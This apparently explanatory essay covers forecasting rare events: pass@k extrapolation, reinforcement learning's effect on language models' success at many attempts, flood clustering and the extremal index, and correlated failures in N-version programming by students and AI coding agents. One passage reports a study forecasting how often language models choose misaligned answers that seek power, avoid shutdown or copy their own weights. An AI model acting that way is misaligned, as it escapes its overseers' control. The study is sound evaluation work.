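The usual way to forecast pass@k for large k is to measure it for several smaller values and extend a straight line on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculate pass@k from that. The hardest problems are hard to tell apart, because a problem with p = 0.0001 has a 90% chance of no successes in 1,000 attempts and would then look the same as one with p = 0.00001. But the researchers know how many problems have no successes, and they choose the distribution that best fits this number and the other results.

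On artificial data with a known exponent, fitting the distribution gave about a tenth of the other method's relative error, or the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. On the real data for Pythia, the two methods gave similar exponents.

However, both the theorem and the fitted distributions assume that no group of problems has p = 0 exactly. The data cannot confirm this, because the model has a 5% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row on a problem with p = 0.0003. A power law fitted to such data predicts that the model will eventually solve every problem, even if 1% of them are impossible for it.

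Whether p can be exactly zero depends on how the model picks its tokens. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution, though this would take impractically many attempts. But a common setting, which they also use, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability at each step. If every correct solution needs a token outside that group, p is exactly zero.

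### Training that helps the first attempt and hurts the hundredth

Further training can change these success rates. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes outputs like the correct ones more likely. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts, k, rose to tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

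Some of the base models' successes after many attempts could have been lucky guesses, since the mathematics checker tests only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model solved 25 of these problems and gave valid reasoning at least once for 24. The trained model also solved 25 and gave valid reasoning for 23.

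*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that other researchers link this reversal to a collapse in the diversity of the trained model's answers. Attempts at one fixed problem are still independent after training, even if they look more alike, but p rises on some problems and falls on others. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Yue and colleagues found that training left more Minerva problems with success rates near 1, fewer with rates of 0.1 or 0.2, and more with no successes. Spreading p out in this way raises its variance, and with it the correlation between two attempts at a randomly chosen problem.

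In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proposes a mechanism in which the model has a limited set of methods, and training makes it use those with the highest average success more often, at the expense of the others. Suppose that method A works half the time on 80% of the problems, method B works half the time on the other 20%, and neither works on the other's problems. A model that picks each method equally often has a success probability per attempt of p = 0.25 on every problem. If training makes it pick A 99% of the time, pass@1 rises from 25% to 40%. On the problems that need B, however, p falls to 0.005, and pass@100 over the whole set drops from almost 100% to 88%. The untrained model has the higher pass@k from k = 6 onwards. Training also raises the correlation between attempts from 0 to 0.16.

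Liu proves that if each method solves some problems that no other method can, any training of this kind that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The base model is then certain to overtake the trained model at large k if, in addition, the hardest problems can be solved only by methods with below-average success. Without that second condition, it may never overtake. If one method is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve pass@1 without lowering the success rate on any problem. Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but the proof assumes a fixed set of methods, so it does not rule out training that teaches the model a new one.

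A lack of randomness explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Other experiments have given mixed results. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a base model with 7 billion parameters caught up with its trained version at k = 64 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 32 billion parameters, the trained model stayed ahead at every k tested. On a set of logic puzzles, which the models had probably seen less of before, training extended the range of solvable problems at both sizes. According to the paper, pass@k is also sensitive to sampling settings.

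*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clearer gain for a model trained to write formal specifications of programs. The trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the starting model, before reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The starting model had already learned from worked examples, so the comparison differs somewhat from the one Yue and colleagues made. The gap also narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so it is unclear how large it would be with many more attempts.

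The results make it unlikely that training always hurts performance at large k. They fit better with Liu's conditions, under which the outcome depends on whether the hardest problems need methods that training makes rare. It is less clear which models gain most. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* suggests that stronger starting models find new solutions more easily, while *AuXSpec* cites a report that prolonged training extends a model's range most when the starting model is weak.

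Developers can also train for pass@k itself. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the formulas for this method, which bases the reward on whether a group of k attempts contains a correct answer. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and the training considers groups of four. A correct attempt gets a weight of 1 if it is the only one, but only 0.12 if four attempts are correct, because nearly every group already contains a correct answer. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, although there is no correct attempt to reinforce when all eight fail.

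### From a thousand test queries to a million

Developers hope that a model never produces a harmful output, however many queries it answers. Tests typically cover hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models may answer billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries with no harmful outputs rules out only average rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 harmful outputs in a million queries.

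In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such outputs before any appear. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. If the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one harmful output can be calculated with the same product used for the yearly hazards of war, replacing the hazards with elicitation probabilities.

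If n queries are independent random draws, the chance that none produces a harmful output is (1 - m)^n, where m is the average elicitation probability. The same formula works for one attempt at each of a hundred problems, but not for a hundred attempts at one problem. However, m may depend almost entirely on queries too rare to appear in a test. Suppose one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.5 and all the others have zero. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including such a query, but a million queries in deployment have a 99.3% chance of producing the harmful output.

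Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous these rare queries are by extrapolating from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They draw on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, and assume that -log p for the worst query in n falls as a power of n. Suppose that the worst query in a hundred has p = 0.0001 and the worst in a thousand has p = 0.001. The tenfold increase in queries reduces -log p by a quarter. Two more tenfold increases would each reduce it by another quarter, giving p of about 0.02 for the worst query in 100,000.

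In an experiment on misaligned actions, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and asked the model questions with two possible answers. In the misaligned answer, the model would gain power, avoid being shut down or move its own weights elsewhere. They used test results from at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test results. When no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

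Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a prompt would make the misaligned answer the more likely one. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of more than 10,000. The tests used artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to them may not match how it acts in an open-ended task.

How a system turns probabilities into actions also affects how dependent the trials are. If it always gives the more likely answer, a prompt with a 40% probability of the misaligned answer never produces it, and a prompt with a 60% probability always does. Repeating the same question then adds no risk, because every trial has the same outcome.

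The forecasts also assume that queries in deployment are drawn independently from the same distribution as those in the test. Queries are not independent when users copy prompts from one another. Suppose that one query in a million always produces a harmful output. A million independent queries then have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output. If 1,000 users each send the same 1,000 different queries instead, the chance is only 0.1%, but any harmful query would produce 1,000 harmful outputs. The expected number of harmful outputs is one in both cases.

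Other departures from the assumption make harmful outputs more likely. A user who changes a request after each failure is like the person who tries every key on the ring. Using the model for a new purpose can raise the elicitation probabilities of many queries at once, and more tests with the old kind of query wouldn't reveal this common cause. Jones and colleagues studied neither adaptive users nor changes in the kind of query, and their simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as their tests. They suggest also measuring elicitation probabilities during deployment, so developers can update the forecast as users' queries change.

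## Floods that come in clusters

A language model's attempts at one problem all share the problem's difficulty, no matter how many attempts separate them. A river's water levels are also dependent, but the dependence fades with time. High water today makes high water tomorrow very likely but has almost no bearing on the level on a day next winter. Mathematicians use the term mixing for dependence that fades until distant trials are almost independent. An argument that an event must happen eventually can rely on mixing instead of independence, although the event may take much longer to happen.

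In *Ordinal Patterns in Clusters of Subsequent Extremes of Regularly Varying Time Series*, Oesting and Schnurr (2019) analysed the Rhine's daily discharge at Cologne, the volume of water flowing past the gauge, over 197 winters from December 1816 to March 2013. Discharge exceeded their higher threshold on 2.5% of the winter days. Those roughly 600 days formed only 114 unbroken runs, averaging just over five days each. At a lower threshold, which 5% of the days exceeded, there were 200 runs of about six days each.

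This clustering left many winters without a flood. The 114 runs fell in at most 114 winters, so at least 83 of the 197 winters (42%) had no day above the higher threshold. If the same number of high days had occurred independently, only about nine winters would have had none.

A large river stays high for days after heavy rain because the water takes time to travel down the valley and through the ground. D'Arcy and Tawn (2024), in *Extremal properties of max-autoregressive moving average processes for modelling extreme river flows*, found that extreme flows on the Thames at Kingston depend strongly on one another up to about two weeks apart, and progressively less after that. On the Rhine, extremes more than 40 days apart are close to independent, and Oesting and Schnurr treat separate winters as fully independent. *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (2026)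 similarly assumes that each day's heat depends on the day before, but that each season is independent of the last.

### The extremal index

The extremal index, written theta, is one over the average size of a cluster, for thresholds high enough that few days exceed them. If events come singly, theta is 1. Runs averaging 5.2 days, as at Cologne, give a theta of about 0.19. When each of n days has a small probability p of being an event day,

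P(no event in n days) ≈ exp(-theta n p)

If days were independent, the chance of no flood in n days would be (1 - p)^n, which is close to exp(-np). Clustering reduces the effective number of trials to theta n, so a Cologne winter of 121 days counts as only about 23 independent days.

In *Some variations on the extremal index*, Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021) explain where theta comes from by cutting the record into blocks. Each block has r days, many more than a typical cluster but far fewer than the whole record. A block contains r × p event days on average. Since event days come in groups averaging 1/theta days, the chance that a block contains any is about theta × r × p. There are n/r blocks, which are almost independent because most days in one block are far from those in the next. The chance that every block is free of events is then (1 - theta × r × p)^(n/r), or roughly exp(-theta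 × n × p).

The statistician Ross Leadbetter worked out conditions under which this reasoning is valid. The series must be stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time. It must also satisfy a condition he called D, which requires that when two stretches of days are far apart, whether the first stays below the threshold has almost no effect on the chance that the second does. Condition D doesn't limit the dependence between neighbouring days, so it allows clusters. A further condition, D′, rules them out by requiring that, at high thresholds, an event day is very unlikely to be followed closely by another. *Extreme Value Laws for Superstatistics* (2014) describes D as a weak form of mixing and D′ as a non-clustering condition. If both hold, theta is 1, and the highest value in a long record behaves as it would for independent days.

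Mixing also makes an event certain to happen eventually. Suppose the event has a 1% chance of happening on any given day. Because mixing makes the influence of past days fade, we can pick an endless series of days, each far enough after the last that the event still has at least a 0.5% chance of happening that day, even if it happened on none of the days picked earlier. These hazards sum to infinity, so the event is certain to happen on one of the picked days.

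### Event days in runs of five

Suppose that event days make up 1% of all days and come in runs averaging five, so theta is 0.2. A hundred days are then equivalent to 20 independent days, and the chance that none of them is an event day is exp(-0.2), or about 82%. If days were independent, it would be 37%. The expected number of event days is still one in every hundred, so the 18% of hundred-day periods that contain any event days contain five or six on average.

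The average interval from one event day to the next is also still 100 days. A record of a million days contains about 10,000 event days, so the intervals between them must average about 100 days however the event days are arranged. This follows from Kac's lemma, by which the average return time is one divided by the probability of the event. Varandas (2014), in *A version of Kac's lemma on first return times for suspension flows*, dates the lemma to 1947.

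But someone who starts waiting on an arbitrary day will wait nearly 500 days on average. That is because, out of five successive intervals between flood days, four typically last a single day, connecting neighbouring days in the same run. The fifth stretches from the end of one run to the start of the next and lasts 496 days on average. The five intervals add up to 500 days, which gives Kac's average of 100 days per interval.

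An arbitrary day almost always falls in one of the long intervals, which contain more than 99% of all days, and the longer an interval is, the more likely it is to contain that day. If a new run is equally likely to start on any quiet day, the interval around an arbitrary day averages nearly 1,000 days. The day is on average halfway through it, so the remaining wait averages nearly 500 days. Kac's average weights every interval equally, whereas the average wait gives more weight to longer intervals. *Higher order return times for φ-mixing measures* (2025) shows that when dependence fades, the typical wait is Kac's 1/p divided by theta, as long as theta is above zero.

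*Invariance properties of limiting point processes and applications to clusters of extremes* (2022) explains that the same bias affects the measurement of clusters. If every event day has a one-in-five chance of being the last in its run, the average run is five days long. But a researcher who picks event days at random and measures the run around each one will find an average of nine days, because long runs contain more of the event days. She would then estimate theta as 0.11 instead of 0.2.

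### What "100-year flood" means

A 100-year flood is a water level that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year. *Modelling the clustering of extreme events for short-term risk assessment* (2019) notes that people also describe the 100-year "return period" as the expected wait between floods, and that the term has long confused the public and decision makers.

Clustering within a year doesn't affect the definition, because a flood lasting five days still produces only one yearly maximum. But it matters to an engineer who works from daily readings. A century has about 36,500 days, so she might take the level that the river exceeds on one day in 36,500 as the 100-year flood. If such days come in runs of five, however, that level is the 500-year flood. The true 100-year flood is lower, and the river exceeds it on average five days per century. Northrop (2015) notes in *An efficient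 semiparametric maxima estimator of the extremal index* that estimates of the highest levels from daily data are too high if they don't allow for theta.

Clustering between years is more serious for the people who live by the river. Suppose that flood years make up 1% of all years but come in runs averaging two. The average interval between flood years is still 100 years, but the average wait from an arbitrary year is nearly 200. The chance of a century without a flood is 61%, compared with 37% if flood years were independent. In the year after a flood, the chance of another is 50%. A resident who has just been flooded would therefore be badly wrong to expect the next flood in a century, even though that is the average interval.

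There is some evidence that floods cluster on time scales longer than a single storm. *Modelling the clustering of extreme events* examined a river in south Devon, England, where floods from apparently separate storms came close together. The paper attributes this to underlying conditions that vary over time, making floods more likely in some periods than in others. A single return period cannot describe the risk in both kinds of period.

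### How well a short record fixes the index

Northrop estimated theta for storm surges at Newlyn, on the coast of Cornwall. A surge is the rise in sea level that the weather adds to the tide. The record has 2,894 readings from 1971 to 1976, each the largest hourly surge in a 15-hour period.

Northrop divided the readings into blocks of 20 and took the highest in each. In an independent series, the highest of 20 readings is typically above about 95% of all the readings in the record. When the high readings are bunched together, many blocks contain none of them and so have a lower maximum. If F is the share of all readings below a block's maximum, then -20 log F averages 1 in an independent series and 1/theta in a clustered one. He calculated this quantity for every block and estimated theta as one over the average.

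Five years of data gave a usable but imprecise estimate for theta of 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.30. A cluster at Newlyn therefore averages about four readings, or two and a half days. Across the confidence interval, the average wait for an extreme surge ranges from about three and a half to five times as long as it would be if surges were independent.

Northrop also reports what other methods gave on the same data. An older method based on block maxima put theta at 0.28, but with a standard error of 0.21. That is compatible with clusters averaging one and a half readings, and also with clusters dozens of readings long. The "intervals" method of Ferro and Segers gave 0.22, with a standard error of 0.05. It uses only the times between successive events. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) gives the formula as

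theta = 2 × (sum of (T - 1))^2 / (N × sum of (T - 1)(T - 2))

where each T is the time from one event to the next and N is the number of such times. A T of 1, for two events on neighbouring days, adds nothing to either sum but still counts towards N, so more clustering gives a lower theta. For the event days in runs of five, the formula gives 0.20, as it should.

Unlike the intervals method, simpler methods require someone to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins, and that decision affects the estimate of theta. Oesting and Schnurr end a run as soon as the Rhine drops below the threshold for one day, so two peaks of the same flood may count as two clusters. Requiring a longer break would have produced fewer, larger clusters and a lower theta. *Clustering of extreme values* names the choice of how to separate clusters and the choice of threshold as the two usual sources of uncertainty.

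The Yellow River in China shows how much the threshold can matter. In one part of its record, *Statistical analysis of the water level of Huang He river (Yellow river)* (2019) found a theta of about 0.25 for thresholds up to 57.06 metres. Above that, theta rose, reaching 1 at 57.8 metres. The highest levels may come singly, or theta may have risen because few readings exceed a threshold near the top of a record. If only one reading is left, it necessarily forms a cluster of one.

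Estimates can also be too low at ordinary thresholds. Northrop simulated a series in which clustering vanishes at extremely high levels, so that the true theta is 1, and every method he tried underestimated it. This is a problem for planning flood defences, because the floods that matter most are often higher than any in the record, so their theta has to be extrapolated.

A changing climate can also look like clustering. If rainfall is increasing, more of the days above a fixed threshold will fall late in the record. *A novel statistical workflow for nonstationary modelling of successive Fréchet extremes* (2025), which applies the intervals method to daily rainfall, accounts for this by letting the threshold vary with whatever is driving the extremes.

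### Memory that fades slowly or never

Dependence between extremes on the Rhine seems to be nearly gone after 40 days, but it may last far longer in some other natural records. Harold Hurst, a hydrologist who spent much of his career on the Nile, drew attention to such persistence in a 1951 paper on how much water reservoirs need to store. The Nile tended to have long stretches of wet years and long stretches of dry ones.

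One explanation is long memory, in which the correlation between two readings falls as a power of the time between them. *Power-Law Persistence in the Atmosphere* puts the exponent for river flows between 0.3 and 0.9, and in most cases near 0.4. With an exponent of 0.4, making the time between readings ten times as long reduces their correlation by only 60%. In fractional Gaussian noise, a standard model of long memory, the average of 100 years is then as uncertain as the average of about six independent years.

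Long memory lengthens the quiet spells between floods. *Return interval distribution of extreme events and long term memory* (2008) explains that without memory, the intervals between extremes are independent and follow an exponential distribution. With long memory, they are neither independent nor exponentially distributed. Long intervals tend to follow long ones, and short intervals short ones. A town that has gone a long time without a flood is therefore likely to wait longer for the next one than the average interval suggests.

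The extremal index, theta, can miss this clustering entirely because it describes clustering only in the limit of extremely high levels. Buriticá and colleagues give a condition under which any stationary Gaussian series has a theta of 1, and correlations that fall as a power of the time gap satisfy it. Such a series can still have very long quiet spells at the thresholds people use in practice, although *Extremal Index, Hitting Time Statistics and periodicity* (2010) takes a theta of 1 as a sign that a process has practically no memory.

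Even so, a flood is certain to happen eventually in such a series, because the correlation fades to zero. The earlier argument, which uses days chosen further and further apart, still works, but the gaps have to be much longer.

It fails if part of the dependence never fades. Suppose a town lies behind an old embankment of unknown height. There is an 80% chance that the embankment is higher than any flood the valley can produce. Otherwise, the river overtops it in 5% of years. The town's chance of flooding in any given year is then 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. Even if the river's levels are independent from year to year, the town's floods are not, because the same embankment protects it every year.

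The table compares this town with two others that also have a 1% chance of a flood in any given year. It uses the approximation exp(-theta n p) for the clustered years.

| Chance of no flood in | Independent years | Flood years in runs averaging five | Embankment of unknown height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 37% | 82% | 80% |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 14% | 80% |
| 10,000 years | almost 0 | almost 0 | 80% |

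A century without a flood is almost equally likely in the second and third towns, so such a record does little to distinguish them. Yet the second town will eventually flood, while the third most likely never will. A survey of the embankment might show which town is which, but more data on the river's flow would not.

Kac's lemma doesn't give the right interval for the third town either. *The prediction of future from the past* (2012) states the rule that the average interval is one over the probability for ergodic systems, in which any single history, if it is long enough, shows every event at its true overall frequency. The town behind the embankment is not ergodic, because floods come every 20 years on average if the embankment is low and never come if it is high. Neither case has the average interval of 100 years that the 1% probability seems to imply.

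## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs

Separately written programs can have correlated failures because they all receive the same input, and some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. A town's floods are correlated in a similar way when the same embankment protects it every year.

N-version programming uses several programs to guard against mistakes in any one of them. Separate teams each write a version from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The versions run side by side on every input, and the system acts on the majority answer. Chen and Avizienis proposed the technique in the 1970s as a counterpart to redundancy in hardware. Redundant hardware can use identical parts because they tend to wear out at different times. Copies of one program would all contain the same mistakes, so the versions need different authors.

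If each of three versions fails on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the others, the majority fails with probability

3p^2(1 - p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3

For p = 0.001, this probability is about 0.000003, more than three hundred times lower than for a single version. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. Some advocates argued that each version would need less testing, and one suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists.

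### The launch interceptor experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points in a plane and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the fifteen answers, using rules given in the input, to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

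The students could consult any textbook but could not discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson removed ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed. Each finished program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million further tests.

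The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst failed on just under 1%. The average failure rate was 0.07%.

But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. To find out how many such tests to expect, Knight and Leveson used the failure rates of the individual versions, p1 to p27. Under independence, the chance that no version fails on a test is

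P0 = (1 - p1)(1 - p2) ... (1 - p27)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P1 = P0 × (p1/(1 - p1) + p2/(1 - p2) + ... + p27/(1 - p27))

If the programs failed independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same test would be 1 - P0 - P1, which gives about 126 tests in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected count, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

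The larger coincidences are even harder to explain by chance. If the versions failed independently at the same rates, we would expect three or more to fail together on less than one test in a million. They did so on 704 tests, including two on which eight versions failed.

Programs by students who had taken different courses also failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of the same tests. That Irvine program failed only 936 times in a million, so the two would probably never have failed together if their failures had been independent.

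Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of these involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the task required. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Because of this, one program failed 231 tests and another failed 37 of the same tests. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification.

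### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate development does not make programs fail independently. They considered all the programs that the available programmers might write from a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written d(x), is the probability that a program chosen at random from this population fails on x. The average of d(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, is p, the failure rate of an average program.

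Fix one input x. Two teams that work separately are like two independent draws from the population, so both of their programs fail on x with probability d(x) × d(x). Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of d(x)^2 = p^2 + Var(d)

because the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The failures are independent on each input and yet dependent overall, just as a language model's attempts are independent once the problem is fixed. The excess over p^2 disappears only if d(x) is the same for practically every input, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

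Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with d = 0.5, and the rest have d = 0. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%, of inputs. They actually fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs, a hundred times as many.

A majority vote among three such versions does not reduce the failure rate. On a hard input, each version is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority, so the vote fails on 0.5% of inputs, as a single version does. The table compares this example with three other populations that have the same average failure rate.

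| Difficulty of the inputs | One version fails | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails | Majority of a very large number fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.005 on every input | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% | almost 0 |
| d = 0.1 on 5% of inputs | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.14% | almost 0 |
| d = 0.5 on 1% of inputs | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| d = 0.8 on 0.625% of inputs | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.56% | 0.62% |

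In the last row, voting makes the system worse because most programs get the hard inputs wrong and outvote the few that get them right. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting is never worse on average than a single version if no input has a difficulty above 0.5. If some inputs are harder than that, there may be a best number of versions, beyond which adding more increases the failure rate. In one of their examples, that number was seven.

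They also worked through a case they considered realistic, in which about 99% of inputs have no difficulty and none has a difficulty above 0.1. A vote among five versions reduced the failure rate by a factor of about a hundred. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take seventeen versions instead of five.

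When single failures are rare, even a small correlation can make joint failures much more common. On average, two of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together on about 13 tests in a million, compared with the 0.5 expected from p^2. The difference is an estimate of Var(d). It corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.018, but it made joint failures 26 times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

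These formulas describe an average over all pairs of programs that might have been written. Two particular programs may have faults that never coincide, which makes the pair more reliable than if their failures were independent. A developer who commissions two versions cannot count on getting such a pair.

### Different methods for different teams

If all the teams draw on the same population of programs, Var(d) can never be negative, so on average they can never do better than independence. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when someone makes the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques. Each method then has its own difficulty function. If dA(x) and dB(x) are the difficulties for methods A and B, and pA and pB their averages, one version of each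 kind fails together with probability

P(both fail) = average of dA(x) × dB(x) = pA × pB + Cov(dA, dB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for it.

Suppose that each method has d = 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere. If the same 1% is hard for both methods, the two versions fail together on 0.25% of inputs, as before. If only a tenth of the hard inputs are the same, they fail together on 0.025%, which is still ten times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent. If none are the same, the two versions never fail together, so the rate is lower than under independence.

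A mixed pair, with one version made by each method, fails together no more often than the average of a pair that uses only A and a pair that uses only B. This is because the square of dA(x) - dB(x) is never negative, so dA(x) × dB(x) is at most the average of dA(x)^2 and dB(x)^2. But if one method is much better than the other, two versions made with the better method may beat the mixed pair. The argument covers systems that fail only when both versions fail. For a two-out-of-three vote, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule that developers could check in practice to find the best mix of methods.

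Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to hardware whose chance of failure varies with its operating conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies it to a program and its tester. The chance that the programmer introduces a flaw and the chance that the tester misses it both vary with the situation. If both find the same situations difficult, flaws escape more often than the product of the two average rates suggests. The paper proposes measuring this by dividing the rate at which a tester misses the programmer's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from another source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 indicates negative covariance, which is favourable.

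### Objections to the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles, criticized the 1986 experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that their own experiments had given different results. In one, six teams wrote flight-control software, and only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. But two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote compares only the programs' outputs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults behind the original results and found that many looked unrelated. The critics had not tested whether the failures in their flight-control experiment were independent. A NASA-led experiment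 with 20 programs from four universities did test this, and it also rejected independence.

Critics also complained that the students had tested their programs too little, since 200 acceptance tests would be far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure fell short of that standard, but pointed out that the students had done their own testing first and that the resulting failure rate of 0.0007 was much lower than any the critics had published. More testing might not have removed the shared faults. A later study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures, possibly because testers overlook the same cases that programmers do.

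The critics also objected to counting every joint failure as a failure of the whole system. If two versions give different wrong answers, the voter can detect the disagreement and raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed, since the extra versions are meant to keep it running. They also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, as the critics had suggested, and got the same outcome. The objection matters more when the system can stop safely. The Swedish railway turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed, but an aircraft in flight still needs an answer.

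The critics also argued that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left too little room for diversity. Their own specification was 64 pages long. Knight and Leveson replied that theirs was short because it gave no advice on how to write the program. The longer one, they said, prescribed algorithms and data structures, which made the versions more alike.

The hardest objection to answer is that the programs were small, the longest having about a thousand lines, and the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson noted that their critics had also used small programs written by students, and that one participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience. One programmer's errors are weak evidence about large projects. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for this particular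 problem, and that nobody should assume it for critical systems without evidence.

### The same specification for coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting code. Using five agent systems and 23 models, they asked each model for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. They then ran the other 48 programs on a million random tests.

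These programs failed less often than the students' had. On average, each failed on 387 tests in a million, compared with about 700 in 1986. Of the 48, 27 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when independence predicted 115. That excess is smaller than the tenfold one in 1986 only because the worst program raised the prediction for the whole group. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures among themselves, against an expected 2.7. The Python group and the Rust group also had 419 each.

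The number recurs because the programs share one large set of failures. The published counts of pairs and triples imply that 18 of the 21 programs with any failures fail on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those 18 fail on no others. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these inputs have an estimated difficulty of 18/48, or 0.375, and nearly all other inputs have a difficulty close to zero.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points and checked its radius. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The fault rarely shows up in random tests. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

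Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of faults, where the specification was unclear about how to compare angles. It fits the circle fault less well, because the specification was clear about what to compute and the programs computed something else.

Changing the agent or the language made little difference. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 55% of those from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same agent. The figure for pairs in different languages was also 55%. Only the programs from OpenAI's Codex had no failures, which may reflect the quality of its models more than any difference in method. So these changes did not produce the separate difficulty functions Littlewood and Miller had in mind. The models have overlapping training data,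 and a misunderstanding about circles leads to the same errors in Rust as in Python.

Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a group, and the proportion with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

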